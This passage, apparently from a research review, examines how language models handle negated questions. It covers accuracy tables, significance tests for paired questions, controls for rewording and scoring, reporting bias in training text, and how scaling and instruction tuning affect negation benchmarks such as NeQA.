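Negation also matters when a model has to judge what someone ought to do. Hasan and colleagues cite an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026), in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation. Each model was given an ethical dilemma, such as whether a poor repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery, and had to agree or disagree with a proposal that he should, or should not, do it. Disagreeing with "should not" counted as endorsing the robbery. The four small open models agreed with 24% of the "should" proposals and 23% of the "should not" proposals, so they mostly disagreed with both kinds. In a sample of replies from all 16 models, human coders found that 38% of the apparent endorsements were not genuine, often because the written reasoning opposed the action. The audit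 shows that some models give unstable judgements under negation, but it did not test whether they obey an instruction such as "do not delete this file".

### Reasoning and the strongest models

Yoon and colleagues do not say whether any of their eight models could reason before answering. For the open models, they report only that the program always took the most probable token. Their internal analysis of four of these models treats the answer as starting directly after the prompt, which suggests that those four answered without reasoning first. They give no similar evidence for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, so it is unclear whether those models' results, 48.0% and 60.3%, reflect how they perform when they have time to reason.

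That could make a large difference. Kim and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 7B with a version trained on 1,000 examples of extended reasoning, and ChatGPT with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Both comparisons used free answers to the trivia questions. The last column is again calculated from their figures.

| Model | Affirmative right | Negated right | Repeated when affirmative right |
|---|---|---|---|
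| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.8% | 49.7% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B trained to reason | 86.0% | 80.6% | 20.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 89.3% | 55.3% | 48.1% |
| o1 | 91.3% | 62.9% | 38.5% |

The Qwen comparison is the cleaner one because both versions started from the same model. One of the reasoning version's solutions shows how reasoning can help. On a question about which player was not sent off in a football match, it first wrote that Roy Keane had been sent off, then accounted for the "not" and answered Hasselbaink. The ordinary version answered "Roy Keane".

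ChatGPT and o1 differ in much more than reasoning, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning. Still, o1 repeated more than a third of its correct answers even though it reasons. Asking the four older models for a chain of thought lowered their BLD scores on free answers by only one to three points. On yes-or-no questions, it raised ChatGPT's score from 30.9% to 35.4%.

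A limited search found no question-pair results, with or without reasoning, for the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are not among those models, and the reasoning results come from much older models. Any claim about whether the best current models still fail negated commonsense questions therefore needs a new test. Testers should run the same commonsense pairs with reasoning on and off, where the model allows it, and report the setting with each score.

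## Telling a systematic weakness from noise

Suppose a tester runs a new set of question pairs and the model scores ten points lower on the negated questions. The "not" may be the cause, but the tester has three other explanations to rule out.

| Explanation | How it could produce a gap | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Other questions, or another draw of answers to the same ones, would have given a different result | A significance test that treats each question pair as one unit |
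| Sensitivity to any rewording | The model does worse whenever the wording changes, with or without a negation | Harmless rewordings of the affirmative question |
| Faults in scoring | The scorer rejects good answers to negated questions more often than good answers to affirmative ones | People score a sample of both kinds again |

### How certain the GPT-3 gap is

Rezaei and Reformat report 88.7% for GPT-3 on affirmative questions and 78.7% on negated ones, without a significance test. Their figures are enough for a rough one:

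z = (p_a − p_n) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p_a and p_n are the two accuracies, p is their average and n is the number of answers to each kind of question. With 300 independent answers of each kind, z is about 3.3. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in 1,000 tests.

But GPT-3 gave three answers to each question, and if it answered as if the "not" weren't there, all three were probably wrong. In the extreme case, the three answers to a question are always all right or all wrong. The 300 answers then carry only as much information as 100, and z falls to about 1.9, just below the usual 5% significance threshold of 1.96.

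The truth probably lies between these cases. If r is the correlation between answers to the same question, the effective number of answers is 300 / (1 + 2r), and z stays above 1.96 unless r is greater than about 0.93. One of the sample questions ends with "Name three", so GPT-3 probably gave three different answers, and some questions will have received both good and bad ones. The gap on these ten relations is therefore probably not a sampling accident, but its size is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 16 points with 300 independent answers, and from about 0 to 20 points with 100. Neither interval corrects for choosing relations on which GPT-3 had already done badly, and no calculation of this kind can.

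### Testing the pairs

The formula for z treats the affirmative and negated questions as unrelated samples, although each triple supplies one of each. McNemar's test makes use of the pairing. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model got only the affirmative question right, and c the number in which it got only the negated question right. Then

statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If negation makes no difference, b and c should be about equal. With b = 30 and c = 10, the statistic is 400 / 40 = 10, and the probability of a value at least that large by chance is about 0.002. Pairs with two right or two wrong answers are not counted, because they give no evidence about which question is harder.

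The same accuracy gap can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the errors overlap. Take 100 pairs with accuracies of 89% and 79%, close to GPT-3's scores. If b is 10 and c is 0, the statistic is 10. If b is 21 and c is 11, the accuracies are the same but the statistic is only 3.1, with a p-value of about 0.08. Rezaei and Reformat's published totals don't show which case is closer to GPT-3's actual results.

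With several answers per question, the tester can take the share of affirmative answers that were right for each triple and subtract the share of negated answers that were right. Dividing the average of these differences by its standard error gives a z that accounts for both the pairing and the repeated answers. Several wordings of one question need similar treatment. For some of their error bars, Yoon and colleagues averaged over the wordings of each question and then resampled whole questions.

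Detecting a ten-point gap with 80% probability takes about 235 pairs if b is 20% of the pairs and c is 10%. Detecting a five-point gap with the same probability takes about 940 pairs if one-sided pairs still make up 30% of the total.

### What small test sets can hide

Ettinger's test of BERT on sentences such as "A robin is not a ..." used only 18 subjects in its simple set. *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) extended the test to 770 sentence pairs built from a template and 750 that GPT-3 wrote and the researchers cleaned. Adding "not" changed the larger BERT model's first choice in 33.3% of pairs in the original set, 53.5% in the template set and 40.3% in the GPT-3 set.

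Shivagunde and colleagues suggest that the small set skewed earlier findings about insensitivity to negation. The original figure of six pairs out of 18 supports this, since it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 56%. But on the larger sets, BERT's first choice still doesn't change in about half of the pairs.

Accuracy on the affirmative sentences moved in the other direction. BERT had the expected word among its top five choices for all 18 original sentences, but for only 65.1% of the template sentences and 53.8% of those GPT-3 generated. Sampling error can't explain the drop, because a model with a true rate of 65% would get all 18 right less than once in 2,000 attempts. The new sentences must have been harder. A tester who enlarges a set should therefore compare the old and new items before combining them.

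Adding more pairs doesn't guarantee that a test can distinguish two models. Shivagunde and colleagues calculated the power of McNemar's test, which is the probability of detecting the difference between the two best models. It was 0.01 with the 18 original pairs and 1.00 with the 750 pairs generated by GPT-3, but only 0.04 with the 770 template pairs, on which the leading models had almost the same score.

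### Whether any rewording would do as much

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as separators, spaces and capital letters in labels. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median difference between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, and in the most extreme case LLaMA 2 13B's accuracy changed by 76 points.

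The best and worst of ten formats usually differ more than two formats picked at random. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and the range from best to worst is 7.5 points, two random formats differ by about 3 points on average. A ten-point gap would be unusually large for a formatting effect, but possible. On a fifth of the tasks, the range was at least 15 points in every LLaMA 2 setting.

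A significance test can show that a gap between two models would probably recur with new questions in the same format, but not that it would hold in a different format. When either LLaMA 2 13B or LLaMA 2 70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, McNemar's test on 1,000 items found both leads significant.

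Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring creates much of this instability. They gave seven models six sets of questions, each in 12 paraphrased prompt templates, and scored the results in two ways. The rigid method compared the probabilities of the answer options or matched the text of the reply. In the other method, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

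On a set of science exam questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under the rigid method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a deviation across 12 templates, but 1.7 points would fit.) Sclar and colleagues had mostly used a rigid method, ranking the answer options by probability, so the objection applies directly to their results.

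Total scores can stay stable even when individual answers change. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time. Two templates picked at random would therefore give different verdicts on between 4.5% and 15% of the questions. The totals barely moved because about as many answers became wrong as became right.

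A harmless rewording should produce about as many gains as losses, so b and c should be close. The tester can use this balance as a baseline for negation. If negating the same questions produces mostly losses, general sensitivity to wording does not fully explain them.

Rigid matching cannot explain the GPT-3 gap, because people judged those answers, but the wording of the questions could have contributed. Each relation had one fixed template, and at least one negated template was ungrammatical. It began "What you will not do while", whereas the affirmative version correctly began "What will you do while". Rezaei and Reformat did not try other wordings, so it is impossible to say how many of the ten points came from the wording.

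### Whether the scoring treats both questions alike

A scorer that is equally strict with both kinds of question lowers both scores, but one that wrongly rejects 2% of good affirmative answers and 12% of good negated ones creates a gap of about ten points by itself. This is a risk with free-form answers, because a negated question usually has many more acceptable answers than anyone has listed.

An answer key can be too narrow even for affirmative sentences. When Shivagunde and colleagues asked people to complete sentences from the template set with one word, the participants gave the expected word only 58.5% of the time. Many of the other completions were presumably sensible.

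Using a language model as the judge avoids the narrow answer key but adds a second prompt, whose wording may also affect the results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested this with two equivalent prompts that asked a judge to pick the better of two responses. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions are far too few for a reliable rate, and picking the better response is harder than deciding whether a reply means "Madrid". When Hua and colleagues changed the judge from Gemini to GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2's average accuracy stayed at 90.3%.

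*JudgeSense* (2026) concludes that testers should measure how sensitive a judge is to the wording of its instructions instead of assuming that the effect is small. They can measure it without knowing the correct answers, by checking how often the judge's verdict changes when the instructions are reworded. For question pairs, the tester should report that figure separately for affirmative and negated questions. People should also score a sample of each, because a judge can be consistent and still be wrong.

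### Controls to run with the question pairs

| Control | Example | What the tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| The same question again | "What can a bird do?" asked three times | How much the answers vary with no change at all |
| Harmless rewording | "Name something a bird can do." | Gains and losses against the original question |
| Several wordings of the negation | "What can a bird not do?", "What can't a bird do?", "What is a bird unable to do?" | Whether the gap depends on one expression |
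| Shuffled options | The same four options in four orders | Whether the choice follows the content or the position |

The harmless rewording should change about as much text as the negation does, and the tester should score both by the same rules. Suppose accuracy is 90% on the original questions, 87% on the reworded ones and 75% on the negated ones. Accuracy falls 15 points from the original questions to the negated ones, and about three of those points could come from the change in wording alone.

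For multiple choice, each option should appear once in each position across the four orders. A model that always picks the second option then scores exactly 25%. The labels should also be checked, since Hua and colleagues mention that changing them from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of four open models on the science questions.

### How much the form of the negation matters

Negation can also be part of a word, as in "implausible" or "unreasonable" (lexical negation). *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) tested models on this with invented sports. A prompt might state that Judy Tate plays turboglide and that a certain action is part of turboglide, then ask whether it is plausible that she performed the action. The answer is "yes", or "no" if the question uses "implausible" instead. The prompt already contained the reasoning,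 so the model only had to supply the final word.

Each prompt also contained three solved examples. The table gives accuracy on the sports questions, averaged over ten pairs of words such as "plausible" and "implausible". Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Affirmative word | Negated word, also in the examples | Negated word, affirmative examples | "No" answers in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
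| GPT-4 | 56.7% | 92.3% | 66.6% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.8% | 72.8% | 36.6% | 87.1% |
| LLaMA 65B | 89.0% | 90.7% | 22.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA 30B | 84.9% | 99.0% | 4.9% | 50.2% |
| LLaMA 7B | 63.6% | 58.6% | 49.5% | 100.0% |

LLaMA 30B scored 4.9%, far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing yes or no. It answered "no" half the time, so it was not favoring one word. In about 95% of cases, it gave the answer that would have been right for "plausible", as if the negative prefix were missing. LLaMA 7B failed differently, by answering "no" to everything.

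LLaMA 30B, however, answered almost perfectly when the solved examples also contained the negated word. This shows that it could use the prefix. When the examples lacked that word, it failed because it continued their pattern where the prefix should have reversed it. GPT-4 did worst on the affirmative questions, answering "no" 94% of the time.

The results also varied with the choice of word. LLaMA 65B's 22.8% has a standard deviation of 16.5 points across the ten word pairs, so a test with only "implausible" could have given a very different figure. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, but the reason for testing several wordings still applies.

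A 2026 benchmark by Hasan and colleagues, made up of yes-or-no questions about probability, includes the right controls. Averaged over 29 models, accuracy on the affirmative questions stayed between 67.6% and 71.4% across five phrasings, such as "Is it true that" and "Does it follow that". Replacing the party in the scenario with a meeting or another event changed a typical model's accuracy by about three percentage points. On the negated questions, accuracy ranged from 58.4% for "Is it false that" down to 29.2% for "Does it not follow that".

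They then compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". The models averaged 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with the separate "not", and 25 of the 29 did better with the prefix. The difference is too large and too consistent to be sampling error, but part of it may arise because "Is it not correct that" can sound like a request for agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of the questions with the prefix and 84.5% of those with "not", as this explanation would predict. Telling how much of the difference is model error would require human answers to the same questions.

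The small average effect of affirmative rewordings also hides some very large effects. If two people will each probably attend a party, it doesn't follow that both probably will. Qwen3 14B rejected this inference every time. It rejected the same fallacy only 4% of the time when the question was about one person who would probably attend an event and probably give a presentation there. Neither question was negated. Testers should therefore report the controls for each model separately, since an average over 29 models can obscure one model's instability.

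### What noise cannot explain

Yoon and colleagues' main result is hard to attribute to noise. The eight models they tested repeated 37% to 71% of their correct answers after the question was negated. Random variation and sensitivity to wording both make models change their answers, which would lower these percentages. The models gave free-form answers to factual, logical and visual questions, but the same argument would apply to a commonsense test that counted repeated answers.

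Errors in one direction are also informative if the tester counts changes in both directions. A tester who looks only at affirmative questions the model got right, and counts how many negated versions it got wrong, will find losses even if negation has no effect, because some of the original successes were lucky. McNemar's test avoids this problem by comparing the losses with the gains, which are the questions the model got wrong in the affirmative but right when negated. On yes-or-no questions, a fixed preference for one answer can also produce errors in one direction.

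Scores well below chance, such as those on the NEITHER/NOR questions, are evidence that a model isn't guessing, because guessing would give scores near chance. However, they may not come from a misunderstanding of negation, since a wrong answer key can also produce them.

When many models show the same gap, sampling error in their answers is unlikely to explain it. But the models all answer the same questions, so a badly worded question may mislead all of them, and they have learned from much of the same text. Agreement among eight models is therefore weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

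The last piece of evidence is that models repeat an answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer:

confidence = (1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log p_k)

where k is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_k are their probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a confidence of about −0.16, and the maximum is 0. Averaged over the six open models, the answer change rate fell as confidence rose.

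Random errors should be most common when a model is unsure, not when it is confident. Someone who is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to avoid saying "Madrid" when asked which city is not the capital. More errors at high confidence would fit an explanation in which "not" reduces the original answer's lead by a limited amount. If the reduction is 3 logits, an answer that led by 2 now loses, while one that led by 4 still wins.

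This relationship calls for caution because it varied between models in strength and shape, and for some it was not a steady decline. Confident answers may also come from different kinds of question than unconfident ones. Famous capitals, for instance, are easy to recall and may be what a model tends to say when asked for any capital. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing confident and unconfident answers within one relation, such as countries and their capitals, and leaving out the model's most frequent replies to negated questions. Causal interventions inside the model provide a more direct test.

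### Other questions that people find easy

A model may fail a negated question because the question is so strongly associated with a familiar answer that the model overlooks any detail ruling that answer out, whether that detail is a "not" or something else. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) offers a way to examine this with 100 short puzzles in 20 categories, each built around a tempting wrong answer. One puzzle asks whether someone whose boat needs repairs should walk or sail to a repair dock 100 meters along the shore. The short distance suggests walking, but the boat has to get to the dock.

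Tang tested eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI in March 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, answered 80.3% correctly, and the average was 66.6%.

| Category | Typical mistake | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit physical constraint | Walking to the dock without the boat | 40.0% |
| Wrong vantage point | Trying to observe something from where it is not visible | 40.0% |
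| Scope of a word | Confusing "exactly" with "at least" | 50.0% |
| Negation and exceptions | Miscounting nested negations | 60.8% |
| Broken device | Searching online for help when the internet is down | 60.8% |
| Exponential growth | Expecting growth to be linear | 95.0% |

Negation was harder than average, but six of the other categories were even harder. This suggests that errors on negated questions may be part of a wider weakness, in which models choose a familiar answer despite a detail that should exclude it. Such a weakness would still be systematic, but training a model on the word "not" alone might not fix it.

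The negation category is too small to support much more. It has five questions, none paired with an affirmative version. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the totals of 300 responses per model correspond to three runs. GPT-4o mini did best on negation, with 11 of 15 responses correct (73%), and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning did worst, with 7 of 15 (47%). Extended reasoning appeared to lower GPT-5.4's score by 13 points, a difference of two responses.

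The repeated runs also show that a model's answers can change between attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 74.3% but answered only 58.0% of the questions correctly every time. If each question were asked only once, a pair could therefore show a difference that would disappear on a second attempt.

Tang designed the puzzles to be easy for people but did not test any people on them. On three puzzles, no model gave the expected answer in any run. Tang considers these shared blind spots, but a mistake in the answer key would produce the same result. Having a few people answer these three puzzles would show which explanation is right.

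Testers can borrow the idea by adding affirmative questions whose familiar answer is wrong. For example, "What can a bird with a broken wing still do?" rules out "fly" without using a negation. If a model avoids "fly" there but gives it when asked "What can a bird not do?", the negation is the more likely cause. If it answers "fly" to both, the problem is probably more general.

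## What training text and model size contribute

A model learns from text that birds fly, and the same text may explain why it still answers "fly" when the question contains "not". The usual explanation is that people seldom write down what is obviously false. In 2022 and 2023, researchers found that larger models often did worse on negated questions than smaller ones, largely because they had learned more of the affirmative answers.

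### What writers leave out

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) used phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text to show that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens.

| Word or phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

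By these counts, murder would be about four times as common as breathing. Gordon and Van Durme call this mismatch reporting bias. They attribute it to people leaving out what others already know and writing about what interests them.

Obvious negative facts are an extreme case, since hardly anyone has a reason to write that lions do not live in the ocean. Training text therefore contains few sentences that complete "lions do not live in" with a correct place, but many that connect lions with the savanna. According to the training-text hypothesis, this makes "savanna" the more likely continuation even after "not". Gordon and Van Durme wrote about programs that extract facts from text, so applying their argument to language models extends it.

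One of their examples, "The tree had no branches", implies that trees usually have branches, because people tend to deny what others would expect. For the same reason, a writer who mentions something a bird cannot do will often mention flying. A model that completes "Birds cannot" with "fly" may therefore be imitating its training text quite well, even though most birds can fly.

Reporting bias also makes obvious affirmative facts rare in text, since few people bother to write that a pencil is yellow. But text can convey these facts indirectly. For example, "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. It is harder to think of an ordinary sentence that presupposes that lions do not live in the ocean.

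### What counts against the hypothesis

Models often see negation in their training text. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites counts in which over 28% of sentences in English books contain a negation, as do 27% of those in conversations and about 9% of those in Wikipedia. If models fail negated questions because they have seen too few examples, the missing examples must be of something narrower than negation, such as a question that asks for what is not the case, followed by a good answer.

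A model can also learn from what is absent from its training text. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models correctly treat impossible events as unlikely, because such events are nearly absent from their training data. So a model may represent lions in the ocean as implausible without having read that lions don't live there. But it lacks practice at choosing an implausible answer when "not" makes that answer correct.

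The effect of size also casts some doubt on the hypothesis. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Smaller models had amplified reporting bias in earlier studies, but very large ones such as GPT-3 and PaLM overcame some of it. In the same period, larger models were doing worse on negated questions. If both problems came directly from skewed word counts, larger models should have improved on both.

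The prompt itself also causes some errors. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) had models complete sentences such as "An expectorant isn't a type of ..." Wrong completions were much more common when the prompt began with "An expectorant is a type of medicine", and more common still when a placeholder replaced "expectorant" in both sentences. A learned association between expectorants and medicine cannot explain the errors with the placeholder, so the models were probably repeating "medicine" from the prompt.

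The most direct way to test the effect of training text is to change it. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues did this on a small scale in *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023), using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that comes in several sizes. They took sentences expressing a positive or negative opinion and added a verdict to each, such as "This does suggest it is good" or "This does not suggest it is bad". They varied the share of verdicts containing "not", trained the models on this text and then had them complete negated verdicts.

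| Share of negated verdicts | Accuracy on negated verdicts as models get larger |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | Falls |
| 0.1% | Falls, then rises |
| 1% | Rises |

These results are for one pass through the training text. With three passes, accuracy at 0.01% fell and then rose, and accuracy at 0.1% rose. So the number of relevant examples mattered, as the hypothesis predicts. But 1% was enough, far below the share of negated sentences in ordinary text. The training examples had exactly the form used in the test, which supports the narrower version of the hypothesis, that models lack examples of particular uses of negation. This is also compatible with the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that some models did worst on false facts whose words often occur together.

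### How larger models came to do worse

In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) negated the instructions for nine tasks, three of which tested commonsense reasoning. For example, a model had to complete a sentence with "an inappropriate ending" instead of "the appropriate ending". They tested GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and a similar series called OPT. Larger models did better with the original instructions but worse with the negated ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The average of the two scores stayed near 50%.

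A model that ignores the change of instruction gets exactly that average. If it picks the appropriate ending 80% of the time, it will pick an inappropriate one 20% of the time, and the average is 50% however much it knows. The falling scores therefore show that larger models knew more but were no better at using the negated instruction, not that they were worse at using it.

Three 13-year-olds also did a sample from three of the tasks, and the best method for the models averaged 31.3 points below them. Jang and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the training text favours the original instructions and that large models treat the negative word as a grammatical error. Their negated instructions mostly used words such as "incorrect" and "unnatural", so the results may not apply to questions that use "not".

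The best-known example of inverse scaling under negation is NeQA, a set of 300 multiple-choice questions that does use "not". It won a prize in a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One question reads "A beagle is not a type of ...?" and offers "dog" and "pigeon". In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report results for models trained with between about 10^18 and 10^23 arithmetic operations. The smallest models scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing. Many model series, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all the Anthropic models tested, fell below that beyond roughly 10^22 operations. People agreed with 98% of the answer key, so wrong labels cannot explain the fall.

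According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), larger models also produced more wrong completions after some words other than "not", such as "few" in "Few robins are birds".

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then tested Google's PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. The largest version of PaLM has 540 billion parameters and took about eight times as much computation to train as GPT-3. As model size increased, accuracy on NeQA fell and then rose, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. But the rise was slight, and the largest PaLM still scored below the smallest. The pattern remained when one solved example was added to the prompt. When the example included written reasoning, accuracy rose steadily with size.

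Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had submitted NeQA to the contest, found all three trends in one series of models by changing the prompt. The table shows the accuracy of four GPT-3 models, from smallest to largest, on 100 questions from an expanded NeQA.

| Prompt | Ada | Babbage | Curie | Davinci | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54% | 54% | 36% | 33% | Inverse |
| Question with a hint | 55% | 47% | 35% | 51% | U-shaped |
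| Solved examples | 51% | 55% | 51% | 22% | Inverse |
| Solved examples with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 53% | 65% | Positive |

Zhang and colleagues also report a positive trend for another series, Jurassic, when the examples included reasoning, but this trend was less clear, with scores of 49%, 53% and 51%. When the prompt contained only the question, questions negated by "cannot" or by a prefix such as "un-" showed no clear inverse scaling. Many commonsense questions ask what someone cannot do, so the NeQA pattern may not apply to them.

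### The arithmetic of two-choice questions

Suppose a model identifies the affirmative answer with probability a and independently applies the negation with probability u. A two-choice question then has four possible outcomes.

| Knows the affirmative answer | Applies the negation | Negated question | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right | au |
| Yes | No | Wrong | a(1 − u) |
| No | Yes | Wrong | (1 − a)u |
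| No | No | Right | (1 − a)(1 − u) |

In the last row, two mistakes cancel out, as in the earlier example of penguins in the Arctic. Adding the two rows marked "Right" gives the accuracy on negated questions:

N = au + (1 − a)(1 − u)

For two levels of knowledge, this gives:

| | u = 0 | u = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.6 | 40% | 56% |
| a = 0.9 | 10% | 74% |

The first column shows inverse scaling. A larger model has learned more facts but still doesn't use the negation, so the score drops from 40% to 10%. The second column shows positive scaling. Scores follow a U-shaped curve when knowledge improves first and the use of negation improves later. For example, the smallest model might answer at random and score 50%, the next two might score 40% and 10%, and the largest might reach 74%.

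Rearranging the formula shows where the turning point lies:

N − ½ = 2(a − ½)(u − ½)

More knowledge lowers the score if u is below one half and raises it if u is above one half. When a is one half, N is 50% whatever u is, so a small model that scores 50% on negated questions may be no better at negation than a large one that scores 10%.

Zhang and colleagues use the same formula in a simulation. They set a to the accuracy on the affirmative questions. They compute u from the accuracy t on a separate test, in which the model has to tell affirmative questions from negated ones. Guessing would get half of these right, so they use u = (t − 0.5) / 0.5. They found that a rose fairly steadily with model size, while u stayed near zero and then jumped.

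They did not use the formula to predict actual scores, but their published results make that possible. The next table covers GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, prompted with only the question. The predictions are calculated from the first two columns of scores.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Telling the questions apart | Predicted negated accuracy | Measured negated accuracy |
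|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage | 47% | 49% | 53% | 53% |
| Curie | 51% | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| Davinci, first version | 88% | 51% | 14% | 31% |
| text-davinci-002 | 94% | 95% | 85% | 56% |
| text-davinci-003 | 95% | 99% | 93% | 71% |

The formula predicts the fall and the rise, but its predictions for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are 29 and 22 points too high. With 100 questions, chance could explain a difference of about ten points but is unlikely to explain one of 29. Recognising that a question is negated is evidently easier than answering it accordingly. The measured scores imply a u of about 0.57 for text-davinci-002 and 0.73 for text-davinci-003, compared with 0.90 and 0.98 from the recognition test.

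Another result from Zhang and colleagues fits the formula better. On two groups of questions, GPT-3's affirmative accuracy did not clearly improve with size, and its negated accuracy did not clearly fall. The researchers left those groups out of the main experiments to make the trends easier to see, so the curves are steeper than they would be for a random sample of their questions.

Independence is also doubtful, because Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat their confident answers more often. If a model fails at negation most often on the facts it knows best, it will score lower than the formula predicts.

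With free answers, the arithmetic changes. A model that does not know where lions live can hardly go wrong when asked where they do not live, as long as it names some place. Nearly all the errors then come from knowing the affirmative answer and failing to apply the negation, so accuracy is roughly

1 − a(1 − u)

With u at 0.8, raising a from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers accuracy on negated questions from 88% to 82%. So this accuracy can fall as models get larger, even if they usually apply the negation. To compare model sizes on free answers, testers should use the answer change rate, which comes much closer to measuring u.

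### Whether instruction tuning removed the trend

The table of GPT-3 models also shows that the upturn did not come from size. All three Davinci versions are in the 175-billion-parameter class, but accuracy on negated questions rose from 31% to 56% and then 71%. The versions differed in their further training, including instruction tuning (training on examples of instructions and good responses).

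Truong and colleagues compared the first of these versions, which they call GPT-3, with the last, which they call InstructGPT. In most of their tests, the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another when at least one is negated.

| Test | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, SNLI sentences | 26.7% | 64.0% |
| Inference, MNLI sentences | 35.9% | 54.8% |
| Inference, RTE sentences | 52.5% | 76.7% |
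| Inference, negation of part of a sentence | 46.9% | 64.7% |
| Inference, general and specific terms | 54.0% | 47.0% |
| Synonym or antonym | 50.1% | 68.7% |
| Wrong completions of negated facts (lower is better) | 17.2% | 19.5% |

InstructGPT did better on five of the six classification tests but worse on the sixth, which includes items such as whether "The man does not own a dog" implies "The man does not own a mammal". It was also slightly worse at completing negated facts, the test closest to a negated commonsense question. Hasan and colleagues summarize this study as showing that instruction tuning alone eased the flat or inverse trend, which is fair for most of the classification tests but not for the completions.

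The completion score is also flawed because it depends on factual knowledge as well as sensitivity to negation. It measures the share of probability in a model's top predictions that goes to words on a list of wrong answers, such as "painkiller" after "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ..." A model can score well because it hasn't learned what ibuprofen is. Truong and colleagues found more wrong completions in larger models and concluded that larger models were less sensitive to negation, but better factual knowledge could have produced the same rise.

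Truong and colleagues also concluded that instruction tuning matters much more than size, partly because FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, did better than GPT-3 on "most" of the inference tests. In the published scores, FLAN-T5 is ahead on only two of the five, and only its prompt mentioned negation. InstructGPT's gains are better evidence, although Truong and colleagues point out that its training data may have included similar tasks.

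Inverse scaling sometimes persisted after instruction tuning. In Jang and colleagues' tests, larger instruction-tuned models still did worse than smaller ones on the negated versions of all nine tasks. OpenAI's further training of its models between 2022 and 2023 clearly improved their answers to two-choice negated questions, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from learning to follow instructions in general.

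### Size and negation in newer models

Larger models mostly do better in more recent comparisons. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (2025) tested inference in several languages and found, contrary to earlier work, that increasing size may improve how models handle negation. Accuracy was higher in English than in Czech and German, whose word order is more flexible.

Tan and Blanco tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2. On NeQA, the one-billion-parameter version scored 38% and the three-billion-parameter version scored 63%. The larger version also did better on the four other negation benchmarks they used. In 2022, the largest GPT-3 had scored 33% on NeQA with only the question in the prompt. The larger Llama did considerably better with about a sixtieth of the parameters, though the prompts and possibly the questions differed. Because Tan and Blanco tested only two sizes, we don't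 know whether even smaller versions would have scored higher than 38%.

The clearest comparison comes from the factual, logical and visual questions of Yoon and colleagues, who tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3.

| Gemma 3 | Affirmative accuracy | Answer change rate | Repeated answers as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 20% |
| 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 22% |
| 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 17% |

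The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. The 12B model was better than the 4B model at changing its answer, but it repeated slightly more answers in total because it had more correct answers to repeat. The answer change rate rose with both increases in model size on five of the six question sources. On the sixth, puzzles about fictional people, it fell from 66.4% to 50.4% and then rose to 70.1%.

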